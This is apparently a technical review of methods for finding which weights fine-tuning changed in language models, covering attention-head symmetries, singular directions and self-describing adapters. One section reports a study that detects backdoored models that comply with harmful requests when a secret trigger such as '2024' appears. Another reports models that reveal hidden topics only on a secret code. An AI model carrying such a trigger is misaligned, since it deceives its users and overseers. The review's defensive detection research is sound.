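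One paper finds "commonality neurons" by averaging each neuron's attribution over a whole dataset and keeping those far from the mean. It reports a 96.42 percent overlap between the neurons found on GSM8K's math problems, and concludes from tests across datasets that these neurons are tied to an ability. But averaging makes any ranking more stable, and a neuron that affects nearly every answer would also appear each time, so high overlap alone doesn't show that the neurons are specific to mathematics.

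A change score is more like the second kind of measurement than the first. It adds up the effects of all the training examples, so it may well be useless for finding one memorized fact but still pick up neurons shared across a whole type of task.

### Rotating an attention head

An attention head uses its query and key vectors only through their dot product, which doesn't change if both vectors rotate together. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) shows that applying the same rotation to a head's query and key matrices therefore doesn't change the model's output, and that each head can have its own rotation.

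Consider a head with only two query rows. Fine-tuning changes one weight in the first row by 0.2 and leaves the second row alone. Now rotate the query and key rows of both the base and the tuned model by the same angle:

| Rotation | Score of row 1 | Score of row 2 | Sum of scores | Sum of squared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 45 degrees | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
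| 90 degrees | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

All three versions describe the same two models, but the first row has all of the change in one version, half of it in another and none in the third. The sum of the absolute changes also differs between versions, while the sum of the squared changes stays the same. The same is true of the key rows, so no rotation alters a head's total squared query and key change.

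Most current models allow fewer rotations than this because they use rotary position encoding, which turns pairs of query and key coordinates by angles that depend on a token's position. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) points out that these turns come between the query and key matrices, so general mixing of the rows no longer cancels. According to GaugeQuant, each two-dimensional plane can still be rotated separately, and a Llama head with 128 dimensions has 64 such planes. The rotation in the table is therefore possible only for two rows that share a plane. For queries and keys, one could treat each such pair of rows as a unit and add up the squared changes within it, although the pair is still open to the rescaling problem described earlier.

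Values and outputs have no such protection, because the mixing of value rows described earlier works with any invertible matrix, as *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) shows. Such a matrix can stretch as well as rotate, so it can change even the squared total. The product of the head's output and value matrices stays the same under this mixing, so the size of fine-tuning's change to that product is a score that mixing can't alter. However, this score applies only to the head as a whole, not to its individual rows.

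### Why training can still prefer the given rows

Adam scales each weight's step separately, so its updates depend on the choice of rows in an attention matrix, even though that choice may be arbitrary as a description of what the model computes. For example, if two weights in different query rows have gradients of 1 and 0.01, Adam's first step moves both by about the learning rate η.

If the same head's rows were rotated by 45 degrees, the gradients would be about 0.71 and −0.70. Adam would again move both weights by η, but in opposite directions. Rotated back to the original rows, that is a movement of 1.4η in the first row and 0 in the second. So Adam trains two equivalent versions of a head differently and puts their changes in different places. Plain gradient descent would give the same result in both. Rounding in bfloat16, like Adam, acts on each weight separately.

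This may help explain why Zhu and colleagues found the same bands of changed rows in several reinforcement learning runs, and why the overlap disappeared in the layers they had rearranged.

### Whole heads

Scoring whole heads avoids the problem of rotation, and experiments that remove heads give it some support. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models and found that removing a few selected heads sharply reduced performance on one task while leaving other abilities largely intact. The effect was stronger in larger models. The important heads also clustered in a way that suggests several of them may share keys and values. If they do, the group might sometimes be a better unit than the head.

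Removing certain attention heads can make a model better at a task. In *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for such heads by removing each one separately, then trying every combination of up to three from the ten most promising. On questions not used in the search, removing the chosen heads raised accuracy in all twelve pairings of three small models with four tasks. The largest gain was in arithmetic, where SmolLM3's accuracy rose from 70.4 to 83.5 percent. Several gains were under two percentage points and could be due to chance.

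Nguyen and colleagues suggest a possible explanation based on a simplified model with three heads and two tasks, where one task needs a feature that the other should ignore. Gradient descent concentrated that feature in particular heads. Removing such a head improved one task and harmed the other, even though training had found the best compromise between the two. They don't claim that this happens in the language models. If something similar happens in fine-tuning, a head that changed a lot could be impairing the skill a researcher is looking for.

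*A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) shows that a well-chosen score for a head can provide some information about its function. The score measures how strongly a head can respond to rotary position encoding, and rotating the head's coordinates doesn't affect it. In four models, its rank correlation with how much a head acts as an induction head (one that continues a pattern from earlier in the text) was between −0.55 and −0.74. One could compute the score before and after fine-tuning to see whether a head's role has changed, which can't be determined from the size of Δ.

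Attention heads are a coarser unit than neurons. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, each with about a million query and output weights. If a skill changes only a small part of what a head does, copying the whole head also copies everything else that changed there.

### Singular directions of the weight difference

Instead of choosing units in advance, one can let the weight difference determine them. The singular value decomposition writes the difference of a matrix as

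Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

with the largest term first. For the down matrix, each u is a direction in the residual stream, each v says how much every neuron contributes to it, and σ is the size of the term.

Singular value decomposition of the weight change can reveal a change that neuron scores miss. Suppose fine-tuning moves the down columns of 1,000 neurons by 0.01 each, all in the same direction, and moves one other column by 0.2 at right angles to that direction. The single neuron changes 20 times as much as any other, so it ranks first by neuron score. But the shared change has a singular value of 0.01 × √1000, or about 0.32, compared with 0.2 for the single neuron, so the decomposition ranks the shared change first. The spread-out offset that Lee and colleagues found after toxicity training is roughly this kind of change. Rotating a head's value coordinates doesn't affect the u vectors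 of its output matrix, but stretching the coordinates does.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used these directions to detect behavior that fine-tuning had added. They took the top 20 u vectors from the attention output matrix and the down matrix of each layer. They recorded the range of cosine similarities between the model's activations and each direction during ordinary conversations, then treated any value outside that range as suspicious.

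The researchers tested the method on models with a backdoor, which comply with harmful requests if the prompt contains a secret trigger. In eight of nine setups, it flagged between 93 and 100 percent of conversations with a trigger and fewer than 1 percent of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged 67 percent of conversations with a trigger. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations, and they got a much better result with other words. For models trained to forget a topic, the method flagged between 36 and 95 percent of conversations about it.

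They also examined three public chat models. For each direction, they took the conversations that matched it most and least strongly, out of a million, and had GPT-5.1 summarize them. Emoji came up in 26 summaries for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. Qwen also used emoji more often, in 50 percent of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26 percent for OLMo and 6 percent for Llama. However, the number of directions related to a topic isn't a reliable guide to how much of the training data covered it. Math made up roughly 5 to 8 percent of OLMo's fine-tuning examples but appeared in only 1.5 percent of its summaries.

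Auditors have to run text through the model to learn what a direction means, so they can only find behavior that occurs in the sample conversations. Keeping only the top 20 directions also assumes that the important changes are large, as does scoring neurons by how much they changed. Zhong and Raghunathan compared their method mainly with ones based on activations or outputs, so the results don't show whether the most-changed neurons would have worked as well.

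### Learned features and learned weight components

A feature dictionary can separate features that share a neuron. Researchers can apply one to the base and tuned models and compare how often each feature is active, or train a single dictionary on both. Where this works, the result is much easier to read than a list of neurons, because legal citations and French would appear as separate features.

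Arora and colleagues list several drawbacks. The dictionary only approximates the activations and leaves part of them unexplained, its features can split or absorb one another, and following a model through training takes extra computation. A dictionary also depends on the text used to train it. Zhong and Raghunathan cite a test of how well dictionary features detect a concept, in which the F1 score fell from 0.702 to 0.239 when only 1 percent of the examples contained the concept. Like any difference in activations, a difference in features doesn't show which weights changed.

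Parameter decomposition, which Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed in 2025, splits up the weights instead. It looks for components that add up to the original weights, only a few of which the network needs for any one input. A component can include parts of many neurons, and a neuron can belong to several components, which suits superposition. Splitting Δ this way might separate the changes that help a model interpret pictures from those that affect the style of its answers. However, the method decomposes one network's weights, not the difference between two, so it would first have to be shown to work on models with known changes. Training the components also takes far more work than subtraction.

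### Asking the model what changed

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, don't divide Δ into units at all. They train a model to describe its own weight difference in words:

1. Fine-tune thousands of copies of a base model, each on a known topic, using LoRA.
2. Train one further LoRA adapter so that, when added to any of these copies, it makes the copy name its topic.
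3. Add the adapter to a new fine-tuned copy and ask, "What topic were you trained on?"

In the first experiment, each copy talked about its hidden topic only if the prompt contained a secret code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 copies and tested it on 100 others, without giving it the code. In the second, each copy had learned to write news stories about one event, and a separate adapter had to state the headline. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5:

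| Method | Qwen3-4B: topics | Qwen3-4B: headlines | Gemma3-4B: topics | Gemma3-4B: headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter trained on topics | 4.76 | 1.25 | 4.82 | 1.08 |
| Adapter trained on headlines | 1.22 | 4.22 | 1.16 | 4.56 |
| Question without an adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.00 |

Each adapter did well on the kind of change it was trained on, but hardly better than no adapter on the other kind. Goel and colleagues suspect that more varied training data would help. The topic adapter, which was trained only on rank-1 changes, also worked on full fine-tuning in Gemma, but less well in Qwen. Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, and these got 0 of 100 right in each of the five models tested.

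The method can describe a change without anyone deciding what counts as a neuron, and it is easy to check on models whose training is known. It's unclear whether the adapter responds to the changed weights or to the activations they produce. Its answer is a sentence about what the model learned, so it doesn't identify which weights to copy or restore.
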